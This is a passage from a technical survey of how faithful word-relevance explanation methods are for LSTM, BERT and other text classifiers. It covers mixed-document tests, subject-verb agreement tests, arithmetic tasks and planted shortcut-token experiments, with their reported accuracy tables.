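For the first test, Poerner and colleagues split test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them in groups of ten. Every word kept the label of its original document. The network then classified each mixed document, and an explanation method scored a hit if the word it ranked most relevant to the predicted class came from a document with that label. For example, if the network assigns a mixed document to the electronics newsgroup, the top-ranked word should come from a post in that group.

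One dataset contained positive and negative Yelp reviews, and the other contained posts from 20 newsgroups. The LSTM correctly classified 96.5% of ordinary reviews and 73.0% of ordinary posts. Sometimes a network gave a mixed document a class that none of its ten sentences had, which made a hit impossible. Poerner and colleagues discarded these documents, which made up less than 0.1% of the mixed reviews but 14% to 20% of the mixed posts, depending on the network.

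Unlike the deletion test, this test leaves every sentence intact, which reduces the problem of out-of-distribution inputs. It does not remove the problem, because the mixed document as a whole is still incoherent and unlike the training documents.

### The subject of a verb

The second test uses unaltered sentences and the rule that an English present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) describes a small LSTM trained to process a sentence up to the verb and predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. For "The keys to the cabinet", the correct answer is plural, although the last noun is singular. Linzen and colleagues call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor because it stands between the subject and the verb and has the opposite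 number from the subject.

Poerner and colleagues trained an LSTM of the same design, with 50 units, on part of a collection of 1.58 million Wikipedia sentences. It predicted the verb's number correctly in 99.0% of the test sentences. When it was right, they expected the top word to be the subject. When it was wrong, they expected the top word to be a noun with the predicted number.

They compared the methods with two baselines, one that chose a random word and one that always chose the last word before the verb. That last word is the subject in 66% of the sentences, so a method could do fairly well on this test just by favouring recent words.

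### Results for the LSTM

Poerner and colleagues also introduced LIMSSE, an explanation method that adapts LIME to networks that are sensitive to word order. It takes 3,000 random fragments of one to six consecutive words from the text and runs the network on each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the network's class score from the words in the fragment, and uses each word's weight in this model as its relevance.

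To compare the automatic tests with human judgement, Poerner and colleagues used 188 medical and electronics posts from *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018). Reviewers had highlighted the words a reader needs to recognise the topic. A method scored a hit if its top word was one of these. After Poerner and colleagues removed the posts that a network misclassified, between 137 and 150 remained.

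The accuracies for the LSTM were as follows, with the agreement column covering only correct predictions:

| Method | Mixed reviews | Mixed posts | Highlighted posts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | .93 | .83 | .76 | .67 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | .91 | .79 | .74 | .86 |
| DeepLIFT | .94 | .78 | .70 | .85 |
| Cell decomposition | .92 | .77 | .72 | .86 |
| Occlusion, seven words at a time | .93 | .74 | .43 | .63 |
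| Occlusion, one word at a time | .74 | .60 | .19 | .86 |
| Integrated gradients | .85 | .60 | .21 | .78 |
| Gradient×Input | .81 | .59 | .14 | .73 |
| Gradient, length | .67 | .25 | .07 | .63 |
| Random word | .70 | .22 | .06 | .27 |
| Last word | – | – | – | .66 |

DeepLIFT works much like LRP, but it divides up the difference between the outputs for the real input and a baseline input. Here it also used the signal-take-all rule for gates.

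Raw accuracies are higher on reviews than on posts, but chance is also much higher. With only two classes, most of the ten sentences usually have the predicted label, so a random word scores .70. LRP scores .91 on reviews, which is 70% of the way from chance to a perfect score. On posts it scores .79, which is 73% of the way, so it does about equally well on both. The length of the gradient does slightly worse than chance on reviews, probably because it has no sign.

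LRP is the best or close to the best method in every column. On agreement, it must have found at least 59% of the subjects that didn't directly precede the verb, because the cases where the subject did can account for at most .66 of its .86. However, the tests don't show whether signal-take-all is better than other rules for gates. Poerner's comparison left out the proportional rule, as Arras and colleagues noted in 2019, and also contextual decomposition.

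On the highlighted posts, LIMSSE's lead of .02 over LRP is well within the sampling error for so few texts. However, a gradient method can work on one recurrent network and fail on another trained on the same posts. Gradient×Input scored .14 on the LSTM but .80 on a GRU, a recurrent network with a simpler system of gates. Poerner and colleagues had suspected that the flat parts of the tanh curve were the cause, but integrated gradients should correct for these, and it reached only .21. They suggest that integrated gradients may need more than the 50 points they used.

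### When the evidence is local

LIMSSE is among the best methods on mixed documents, but on agreement it is barely better than always choosing the last word. Both results come from running the network on many short fragments. In a review, this is a good way to find phrases such as "highly recommend", which are evidence on their own and fit within six words.

A verb's number may depend on a word much further back. In one of Poerner's examples, the words "detailed information about the return of the christian religion to the islands" are followed later by the verb "is", whose subject is "information". No six-word fragment contains both "information" and "religion", so a fragment with "religion" gives the network no sign that the sentence already has a subject. The network may well treat "religion" as the subject and predict a singular verb. In this sentence, LIMSSE highlighted singular nouns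 regardless of their role.

Occlusion shows a similar trade-off. Blanking out seven words at a time instead of one raises its accuracy from .74 to .93 on mixed reviews but lowers it from .86 to .63 on agreement. A wide window helps with reviews because their evidence is redundant, but the evidence for agreement is usually a single noun, which a wide window can't separate from its neighbours.

Deleting words instead of blanking them out also lowers accuracy on agreement, from .86 to .79. Poerner and colleagues think deletion disrupts the syntax more than an empty placeholder does.

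These comparisons help in choosing a method because they show which kinds of evidence each one can miss. Poerner and colleagues recommend LRP, DeepLIFT and LIMSSE for tasks that a network can solve with short phrases, but only LRP and DeepLIFT for tasks that depend on distant words.

### Where the expected evidence is wrong

Both tests assume that the network uses the evidence in the expected place, and Poerner and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. A positive review can contain negative sentences and will almost certainly contain neutral ones. Suppose the sentence "The soup was delicious" from a two-star review ends up in a mixed document that the network classifies as positive. If "delicious" contributed most to the prediction, a faithful method will rank it first, but the test will count this as a miss because the word comes from a negative review.

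The agreement test has the same weakness. In "few if any events in history", the subject is "events", but "few" also signals a plural verb. A network could reasonably rely on "few", and a faithful explanation would then count as wrong.

In another example, Linzen's network wrongly predicted a plural verb after "The ship that the player drives", although the sentence contains no plural noun. Linzen and colleagues suspect that the network treated "drives" as a plural noun. If so, a faithful explanation would rank "drives" first. Poerner's test would count that as a miss, because its grammatical labels mark "drives" as a singular verb. This may be one reason why the accuracies are much lower when the network is wrong. On the sentences the LSTM got wrong, LRP scored .52, compared with .25 for choosing the last word and .12 for choosing a random word.

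Poerner and colleagues argue that such exceptions make the absolute accuracies unreliable but don't invalidate comparisons between methods. That holds only if the exceptions affect all methods about equally. Suppose the network relies mainly on words like "few" in 10% of the sentences. A perfectly faithful method would then score .90 on agreement, while a grammar program that always marks the subject would score 1.00 without examining the network. A method with a small lead could therefore be less faithful and just select nouns more often. The gap between LRP's .86 and LIMSSE's .67 is harder to dismiss, especially since there is a clear reason why LIMSSE should fail.

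### How LSTMs keep track of number

Whether the subject is the right answer depends on how the network solves the task, and most sentences give little evidence of this. Linzen and colleagues trained another LSTM on only the common nouns of each sentence, and it was wrong 4.2% of the time, compared with 0.83% for the full network. Sentences with attractors are more informative. When the last noun between a singular subject and its verb was plural, the full network was wrong 6.5% of the time. The noun-only network was wrong 46.4% of the time on sentences with attractors. The full network must therefore use other words to work out which noun matters.

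Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for the mechanism in a larger LSTM, with two layers of 650 units, that predicts each next word of a text. They gave it sentence openings like "the boy near the cars" and compared the probabilities it assigned to "greets" and "greet". They then repeated the test with each unit set to zero in turn. When the subject and the other noun differed in number, accuracy consistently fell to around chance for only two of the units. One mattered only for plural subjects and the other only for singular ones.

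Both units work in much the same way. The input gate opens at the subject and lets the subject's number into the memory cell. It then closes almost completely, while the forget gate stays close to 1, so later nouns hardly change the stored number. A third unit, which is active from the subject to the verb, helps control these gates. Other, short-range units track only the number of the most recent noun. When the network chose the wrong verb form, the two long-range units had almost always stored the right number, and Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the short-range units interfered.

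This mechanism supports the assumption that the subject supplies the number, but other words also play a role because they can affect the gates that keep or erase that number. After "The toys of the boy", the verb should agree with "toys", but after "The toys that the boy", the next verb should agree with "boy". In Linzen and colleagues' network, one unit kept the number of the first noun throughout "of the boy" but reset at "that", which has no number itself but determines which noun the next verb should agree with.

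If "that" acts only by changing gates, LRP with signal-take-all assigns it no relevance. The agreement test can't detect this omission and even favours it, since only the subject counts as a hit. LRP's score of .86 is therefore good evidence that LRP can find the source of the stored grammatical number, but not that ignoring the gates is harmless.

### Singular as the default

A network might also predict a singular verb simply because it has found no plural subject. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) investigated this in the same language model that Lakretz and colleagues studied, using an extended version of contextual decomposition that also credits a phrase for content that passes through gates controlled by other words.

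They calculated which verb form the network would prefer if it used only the subject's contribution, and which it would prefer if it used only its bias terms, which don't depend on any word. Both studies used sentences with one noun between the subject and the verb, so their accuracies can stand side by side, in per cent:

| Subject | Noun in between | Whole network | Without the plural unit | Without the singular unit | Subject only | Biases only |
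|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 99.2 | little change | little change | 93.0 | 99.8 |
| Singular | Plural | 87.2 | little change | 54.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 |
| Plural | Singular | 92.0 | 48.0 | little change | 100 | 0.0 |
| Plural | Plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | little change | 100 | 7.0 |

The biases alone almost always favour the singular. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the network predicts the singular by default and predicts a plural only when the subject provides explicit evidence for it. This default is surprising because the plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as common in the training data as the singular forms.

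If Poerner's LSTM also defaults to the singular, a faithful explanation of a singular prediction might give no word much relevance. The expected heatmap would then be doubtful for every singular subject, and 68% of the subjects in Linzen's corpus are singular.

The singular unit is a reason not to take the default too literally. Removing it reduced accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2% on sentences where a plural noun came between a singular subject and its verb, which would not happen if singular predictions never needed evidence. Jumelet's own results also show that singular subjects provide some evidence. On the same sentences, the subject's contribution favoured the singular 60.5% of the time even without any interaction with the biases inside the LSTM, and 83.5% of the time without the bias of the output layer, which tends to favour plurals.

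Using contextual decomposition here is also somewhat circular, since it is itself an explanation method whose faithfulness is uncertain. Its results depend on how it divides credit between words and biases. For the simplest sentences with singular subjects, the accuracy from the subject alone was 73.3% with one division and 100% with another, although Jumelet and colleagues say their conclusions hold either way. Lakretz's experiment avoids this problem because it changes the network directly and measures the result. Together, the two studies suggest that singular subjects provide evidence, but that the network needs it less than it needs evidence for a plural.

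Neither study examined Poerner's network, which learned only to predict grammatical number. On that network, LRP ranked the subject first in 86% of the sentences with correct predictions. Even if LRP ranked every plural subject first, it must also have ranked about 79% of the singular subjects first to reach 86%.

This doesn't rule out a singular default, because the pointing game considers only which word has the highest relevance. Suppose the score for "singular" is 3.5, with 3.0 from the biases, 0.4 from the subject and 0.1 from the other words. LRP would score a hit, although the subject contributed only a small part of the score. A default could therefore make the hits less meaningful while the accuracy stays high.

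### Agreement in larger language models

*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) adapts the test to larger networks, including a three-layer LSTM language model. The adapted test compares only nouns, and a method passes if its highest-scoring noun has the grammatical number that the model predicted. A word like "few" can no longer cause a miss, but a method can pass even if its highest-scoring noun isn't the subject.

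On newspaper sentences, Gradient×Input passed 45% of the time for the LSTM, worse than the roughly 53% expected from random scores. Integrated gradients passed 82% of the time, and SmoothGrad, which here averages Gradient×Input over 30 noisy copies of the input, passed 78%. On Poerner's much smaller LSTM, Gradient×Input scored only slightly below integrated gradients (.73 and .78). The tests differ, but Ding and Koehn also found large changes when they made the networks smaller, and they warn against applying results from one configuration to another.

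They describe the agreement test as a measure of plausibility, so they added a separate check for faithfulness. They replaced nouns with others of the same number or gender, such as "nun" with "woman", and measured how similar the relevance scores remained. On artificial agreement sentences, SmoothGrad passed the noun test 95% of the time for the LSTM, but its scores before and after the replacement correlated at only about 0.5. Integrated gradients passed less often (89%), but its scores correlated at about 0.7. This check also assumes that the network treats "nun" and "woman" similarly, which it might not.

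In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) applied the agreement test to the Transformers BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3. Each of their roughly 29,000 Wikipedia sentences contains at least one attractor, so a method can't succeed by marking the nearest noun. They explained the difference between the scores of the two verb forms, and counted a hit if the subject was among the top two tokens (words or parts of words).

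The best method depended on the model. One version of LRP treats attention weights as constants, which is equivalent to signal-take-all. Another, AttnLRP, divides relevance equally between the two factors of a product, like the half-half rule that did no better than chance in the LSTM deletion test. AttnLRP scored higher than the first version on the smaller Llama model (.88 to .69) and the smaller BERT model (.78 to .69), but slightly lower on the smaller GPT-2 model (.71 to .74). ALTI-Logit, which traces contributions through the attention layers but not back through the other main layers, scored highest on that GPT-2 model (.87). Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changes between models with such similar components.

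## Adding and subtracting two numbers

The agreement test checks whether the most relevant word is in the expected place, but it gives no expected values for the relevance scores. An arithmetic task can provide them. If a network has learned to compute 0.9 − 0.6, it is reasonable to expect a relevance of 0.9 for the first number, −0.6 for the second and zero for the rest of the input.

Yang, Tresp and colleagues had already tested LRP on artificial sequences in *Explaining Therapy Predictions with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2018). They trained an LSTM to detect whether a sequence of 1 to 32 images of handwritten digits contained a zero. The network was right 97.2% of the time. When they compared a zero with another digit, LRP with the signal-take-all rule gave the zero more relevance about 98.7% of the time.

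In one sequence, LRP also gave high relevance to a 6 that looked like a 0. The test counts this as an error, although LRP may have correctly shown that the network mistook the 6 for a zero. Sequences with two zeros are another problem, because either zero would be enough and a faithful explanation might mark only one. Since the answer key lists only which digits are zeros, it can't show whether the scores have the right size.

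### The task

For their 2019 comparison, Arras and colleagues adapted the "adding problem", which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had introduced in 1996. At each step, the network receives two entries, one of which is zero. At two random steps the number is in the first entry, and at all other steps it is in the second. The network has to add the two numbers in the first row, or subtract the later one from the earlier one. For example:

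| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Second entry | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Expected relevance, addition | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected relevance, subtraction | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The original problem used explicit markers for the start and end of the sequence and for the two numbers. A marker adds nothing to the sum, but the network needs it to identify which numbers to use, so it's unclear how much relevance a marker should get. Arras and colleagues left the markers out so that only the two numbers should have any relevance.

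The inputs for addition were random numbers from −1 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1, while those for subtraction came only from the positive range. The LSTM had one hidden unit followed by a single output weight, for a total of 17 learned parameters. The output layer had no bias because the explanation methods would have ignored it, leaving part of the output unexplained.

The training sequences had 4 to 10 steps, and the 2,500 test sequences had 13 or 14. For each task, Arras and colleagues obtained 50 networks with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁴ on the test sequences, or a typical error of less than 0.01. Only about half of the addition runs and a third of the subtraction runs converged to a good solution. Leaving out the failed runs is reasonable because the expected scores make sense only for a network that has learned the task.

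They compared the relevance scores with the expected ones in three ways. R_a and R_b are the scores of the two relevant numbers, and y is the network's output:

- Correlation of each number with its relevance across the test sequences. It should be 100% for both numbers in addition, and 100% and −100% in subtraction.
- Share of the relevance on the two numbers, (|R_a| + |R_b|) / Σ_t |R_t|, averaged over the sequences. It should be 100%.
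- Mismatch with the output, the average of (R_a + R_b − y)². It should be zero.

No single measure is enough. Suppose a method assigns 0.8 and −0.5 to the numbers in the subtraction example and 0.05 to each of the other six steps. The mismatch is zero because 0.8 − 0.5 is exactly 0.3, but only 1.3 / 1.6, or 81%, of the relevance is on the steps that contain the two numbers. If a method gave every number half its expected relevance, the correlations would be perfect and the share would be 100%, so the error would show up only in the mismatch.

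### Results

The table shows averages over the 50 networks in per cent, with those for addition rounded to whole numbers:

| Method | Addition: earlier number | Addition: later number | Addition: share | Subtraction: earlier number | Subtraction: later number | Subtraction: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
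| Occlusion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100 | 100 | 100 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| LRP, half-half | 29 | 51 | 54 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP, absolute-value | 7 | 12 | 18 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP, proportional | 1 | 10 | 18 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

Four methods are almost perfect on addition, but only Gradient×Input and signal-take-all also do well on subtraction. Their subtraction correlations have a standard deviation of up to 3.5 points across networks, so the small differences between the two methods mean little.

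The mismatch separates the methods in the same way. On subtraction, it is below 0.001 for Gradient×Input and signal-take-all, and 0.04 or 0.05 for every other method. A method that always gave both numbers zero relevance would have a mismatch of about 0.04, so the other methods account for the output no better than that.

A network can add two numbers without tracking their order. To subtract, it must distinguish the earlier number from the later one. Both inputs have the same form, so only the network's state can indicate that it has already read one of them. Arras and colleagues consider this dependence on order the main difference between the tasks, and argue that it makes subtraction relevant to language, where word order often matters.

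### Why occlusion and contextual decomposition fail

Arras and colleagues think that occlusion probably fails because the network was trained only on sequences with two relevant numbers and becomes unreliable when one is missing. Suppose the network correctly outputs 0.3 for 0.9 − 0.6, but outputs 0.1 whenever the later number is missing, whatever the earlier one is. Occlusion then gives the 0.6 a relevance of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 instead of −0.6. Across many sequences, the relevance scores for the later number would have a correlation of −71% with the number itself, close to the observed average of −69%. Other kinds of errors on sequences with a missing number could produce a similar correlation.

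This explanation can't be complete, because occlusion assigned about 75% of the relevance to the irrelevant numbers, and removing one of those leaves both relevant numbers in place. A likely reason is that training never included a step with two zeros. In the subtraction task, every irrelevant number is positive, so the network could learn to close its input gate whenever the second entry is positive. Replacing that entry with zero might open the gate and change the memory cell. In the addition task, where occlusion worked well, irrelevant numbers can have either sign, which makes this rule harder to learn.

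If the networks use the second entry this way, the irrelevant numbers act as markers after all, because they cause the networks to leave their memory unchanged. In that case, it's again unclear whether their relevance should be zero, and occlusion might be measuring a real effect that the expected scores leave out.

Arras and colleagues suspect that saturated gates cause problems for contextual decomposition. These gates have values so close to 0 or 1 that changes in their inputs hardly matter, but the method splits a gate's value among its inputs as if each had a separate effect. For example, if two inputs each add 5 to the sum inside a gate, each gets credit for 0.25 of the gate's value, although removing either one would lower the gate only from about 1 to 0.99.

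Contextual decomposition leaves interactions out of the scores for single inputs, which may also contribute. Unlike addition, subtraction needs these interactions, because whether the network adds or subtracts the later number depends on what it has already stored. The results also vary widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 39 points for the correlation with the earlier number, so the method may work on some of them.

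### Disagreement with the deletion test

These results conflict with those of the deletion test on the sentiment network, where occlusion defined the maximum score, contextual decomposition scored 92 and Gradient×Input scored only 66. Of the methods included in both tests, only signal-take-all did well in both.

Differences between the networks could explain part of the conflict, since the sentiment network is much larger and has a harder task. But the two tests would disagree about occlusion even on the same network. Occlusion would keep its built-in advantage for single deletions, but it assigns three quarters of the relevance to numbers that the formula ignores. It can therefore be the best method for predicting the effect of a deletion and still be one of the worst for recovering the formula.

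Gradient×Input benefits from the choice of task. The formula n_a − n_b has a constant slope of 1 for the earlier number and −1 for the later one, so if a network has learned it well, multiplying slopes by inputs gives almost exactly the expected scores. The method goes wrong where a network's response is curved or flat, which is uncommon in a linear task. Its success at subtraction is therefore a weak reason to trust it on the sentiment network.

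### Conservation does not guarantee faithfulness

Conservation allows each LRP score to be read as a share of the output, but the arithmetic task shows that these shares can be wrong even when they add up. The proportional and half-half rules pass on exactly the relevance they receive at every product of a gate and a signal, but some of it then stays with the biases and much of the rest reaches the wrong steps. On subtraction, the proportional rule puts 15.0% of the relevance on the two numbers, about what they would get if it were spread evenly over 13 or 14 steps.

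The developers of LRP knew that conservation alone was not enough. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) mentions two methods for images that conserve relevance perfectly, although neither depends on which pixels the network used. One divides the output equally among all pixels, and the other gives all of it to the first pixel.

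The paper that introduced LRP, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), contains a subtler example. It considers a rule that divides the output of a linear model in proportion to the absolute size of each term. For 0.9 − 0.6, the rule divides the output of 0.3 into 0.18 and 0.12. These scores add up to the output and both relevant numbers get some relevance, but the number that lowered the output has a positive score. The rule gives every score the same sign as the output, so it can never identify evidence against a prediction.

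Sarpong and Commey add that some LRP rules can assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the model. Conservation doesn't prevent this, because it constrains only the total relevance.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a broader negative result about methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and a baseline. Linearity means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, such methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question first, since running the model repeatedly on chosen inputs may then answer it better than relevance scores.

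Conservation isn't necessary for a good result either, since Gradient×Input doesn't guarantee it and still passes both arithmetic tasks. If a method violates conservation, its scores may not be suitable to read as shares of the output, but they can still rank the inputs correctly.

### One unit and a linear formula

Arras and colleagues call passing the test necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method on more complex tasks. It isn't sufficient because the test network has only one unit, so it can't spread a number over several memory cells or combine many weak pieces of evidence, as a language network can. The formula is also linear, so each number has the same effect whatever the other is, whereas in "never fails" the effect of one word depends on the other.

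The design also favours signal-take-all. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues say that these two tasks force a one-unit network to process the numbers through the signal that enters the memory cell, which is where signal-take-all sends all its relevance. If the numbers to be added were all positive, the network could store their values in its gates instead. They also report that the rule's results get worse when the LSTM has more memory cells, and suspect that gates then store some of the numbers. Practical LSTMs have many cells, so this seriously limits what the rule's near-perfect scores show.

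Passing probably isn't necessary either. In another experiment from the same chapter, a program moves left and right along a line and can pick up a moneybag and coins. Only coins collected after the moneybag earn a reward, and the program receives the whole reward at the end. Arras and colleagues trained an LSTM without forget or output gates to predict this reward from the sequence of events, then explained its predictions with several LRP rules.

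Signal-take-all gave relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag, which affected the prediction through a gate. The network stored the fact that the program had the moneybag and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter. The proportional and half-half rules gave the moneybag relevance, although both had failed at addition and subtraction. The published heatmaps cover only two sequences, and the LSTM was modified. Even so, a rule that fails the arithmetic test can give relevance to an important event that signal-take-all misses, if the network handles that event through its gates.

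## Planting a shortcut in the training data

The arithmetic networks have a single hidden unit and do not process text. To test explanations of a full-sized text classifier against a known answer, researchers can add an artificial rule to real training data and check that the network learns it. If an input contains the words that trigger the rule, a faithful explanation should rank those words first.

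Networks also learn such rules by accident. For example, BERT classifiers trained on the IMDB film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review that contains a rating like "3 out of 10". In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) call a learned rule a shortcut if it would probably stop working when the data changed slightly. They planted shortcuts to find out which explanation methods would reveal them to a developer.

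### Three planted rules

They used the two-class Stanford sentences (SST2), the IMDB reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic (Toxicity). They built three shortcuts from made-up tokens that don't occur in the original texts, and trained a separate network for each combination of dataset and shortcut:

- Single token: #0 gives the text label 0, and #1 gives it label 1.
- Token in context: #0 and #1 have the same effect, but only if a third special token is also present.
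- Ordered pair: the text contains both #0 and #1, and whichever comes first determines the label.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, a blog post about the same study, Filippova and Ebert (2022) illustrate the ordered pair with the tokens "zeroa" and "onea". They start with an existing sentence, such as "a charming and fun movie", which has label 1 for positive. They insert the two tokens in random order at random positions and set the label to match the order. The result might be "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" with label 0, although the sentence still praises the film.

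A sentence with only one of the tokens, such as "a charming and zeroa fun movie", keeps its original label. Bastings and colleagues included examples like this for both two-token shortcuts, so that the network is also trained on sentences where the tokens don't affect the label. The tokens in a pair were at most 50 tokens apart, and the altered datasets were 20% larger than the originals.

### Checking that the network learned the rule

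The first check uses test sets in which every text contains the shortcut. Across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, the LSTM's accuracy averaged 99.95% and never fell below 99.8%. BERT's averaged 99.91%, with a minimum of 99.7%.

For the second check, Bastings and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the original data only. It scored 50% on the same test sets, so the rest of the text doesn't help predict the label. Learning the shortcut lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by at most 0.6 points on average.

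The second check works because the new labels have nothing to do with the original text. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, explain why this matters. If a planted feature always agrees with the correct label, a network can ignore it and still classify well. If the experimenter instead keeps each binary label with probability r and flips it otherwise, a network that ignores the feature has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. At r = 0.5 the limit is 50%, so a network that reliably does better must be using the feature.

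In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) gave the same label to all texts that contained two chosen real words, then tested whether explanations ranked those words highly. But if one of the words nearly always appears alongside another word, the network may rely on that other word instead, and a faithful explanation would score lower. Made-up tokens inserted at random also avoid this problem, because they don't consistently appear alongside any particular word.

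### Precision and rank on the LSTM

Bastings and colleagues tested several versions of the gradient, Gradient×Input, integrated gradients and LIME. They didn't test LRP, occlusion or contextual decomposition, so their results can't show whether the signal-take-all rule would find the shortcuts.

They used two measures. Precision at k is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, averaged over the test texts:

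precision at k = (1/N) · Σ (number of shortcut tokens in the top k) / k

N is the number of texts, and k is the size of the shortcut, which is 1 for the single token and 2 for the others. Mean rank is how far down the ranking you have to read, on average, to find every shortcut token. If the two tokens of a pair rank 1st and 15th, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 15. A perfect method would have a mean rank of 1 for single tokens and 2 for pairs.

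The precision results for the LSTM, which was bidirectional and had an attention layer, were:

| Method | SST2: single | SST2: context | SST2: pair | IMDB: single | IMDB: context | IMDB: pair | Toxicity: single | Toxicity: context | Toxicity: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | .95 | .50 | .51 | 1.00 | .50 | .52 | .37 | .54 | .56 |
| Gradient, mean | .28 | .23 | .28 | .25 | .27 | .20 | .59 | .48 | .60 |
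| Gradient×Input | 1.00 | .76 | .92 | 1.00 | .35 | .81 | 1.00 | .68 | .88 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | .72 | .83 | .99 | .67 | .80 | 1.00 | .95 | .95 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word baseline | 1.00 | .87 | .71 | 1.00 | .71 | .79 | 1.00 | .71 | .78 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | .84 | .85 | 1.00 | .66 | .80 | 1.00 | .85 | .66 |
| Random | .06 | .10 | .10 | .00 | .01 | .01 | .03 | .07 | .06 |

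Every method except the gradient finds the single token almost every time. Shortcuts with two tokens are harder, and no method is best on all of them. Gradient×Input drops from 1.00 to .35 on IMDB when the shortcut changes from a single token to a token in context. Its mean rank there is 212, worse than 161 for a random ranking. At least one of the two tokens must often be near the bottom of the list, which suggests that Gradient×Input assigns negative relevance to a token that helped cause the prediction.

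Mean rank can also make a method look better than its precision does. The gradient's length has a precision of only .37 for single tokens on Toxicity, but its mean rank is 2, so someone who reads the top few words would usually see the token. For the token in context on IMDB, LIME has a higher precision than the gradient's length (.66 to .50) but a worse mean rank (82 to 22). LIME probably puts both tokens at the top more often, but when it misses one, that token can be almost anywhere in the review.

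These numbers come from one training run per network, so small differences mean little. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how much results can vary between runs, at least for attention weights. They gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. An LSTM with attention classified over 97% of the test reviews correctly, but the articles received only 8.6% of its attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

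In a variant of the experiment, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. These articles made up 4.1% of the words and received an average of 15.9% of the attention over 11 training runs. The standard deviation was 25.7 percentage points, even though every network was over 97% accurate. In one run, attention focused on the correct articles, so anyone who tested only that run would have concluded that attention works well.

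### BERT and the effect of configuration

The results for BERT are almost the reverse of those for the LSTM. The gradient's length has a precision of at least .96 in eight of the nine combinations, and .87 for the token in context on IMDB. Gradient×Input has a precision of only .29 to .59. Bastings and colleagues suspect that the gradient is less noisy in BERT because its layers have connections that pass their input on directly. They recommend the gradient's length for finding simple token shortcuts in BERT, but it would be a poor choice for the LSTM.

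Much also depends on settings that a paper might mention only in passing:

| Method | Settings compared | Network and shortcut | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | length or mean | LSTM, SST2, single | .95 or .28 |
| Gradient | length or mean | BERT, SST2, pair | 1.00 or .42 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | class score or probability | LSTM, IMDB, single | .99 or .78 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | class score or probability | BERT, Toxicity, single | .69 or .27 |
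| Integrated gradients | zero or unknown-word baseline | LSTM, Toxicity, context | .95 or .71 |
| Integrated gradients | zero or mask baseline | BERT, SST2, pair | .31 or .71 |
| LIME | 100 or 3,000 altered copies | LSTM, Toxicity, context | .58 or .85 |
| LIME | mask or unknown-word token | BERT, SST2, context | .62 or .88 |

The mean does badly because positive and negative derivatives cancel. If a word's vector has two entries with derivatives of 3 and −3, their mean is 0, but the length of the gradient is about 4.2. Using the sum of absolute values instead of the length makes almost no difference.

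The choice between explaining the class score and explaining the probability matters only for integrated gradients. In these two-class networks, the probability is σ(f), where f is the class score. By the chain rule, its gradient is σ′(f) times the gradient of f. Since σ′(f) is the same for every word in the text, explaining the probability rescales all the gradient or Gradient×Input relevances equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. Integrated gradients averages over many points between the baseline and the input, and σ′(f) differs from point to point. Explaining the probability gives more weight to points where σ′(f) is larger, which can change the ranking.

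Increasing the number of points in integrated gradients from 100 to 1,000 changed the LSTM's precision by at most 3 percentage points. Poerner and colleagues had suggested that the method did badly on their LSTM because 50 points were too few. These results make that explanation less likely, though the networks differ.

The choice of baseline can even change which method scores higher. For the token in context on SST2, integrated gradients on the LSTM scores .72 with a zero baseline and .87 with an unknown-word baseline, while LIME scores .84. A claim that one of these methods is better therefore means little without the settings.

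### Dividing relevance between two tokens

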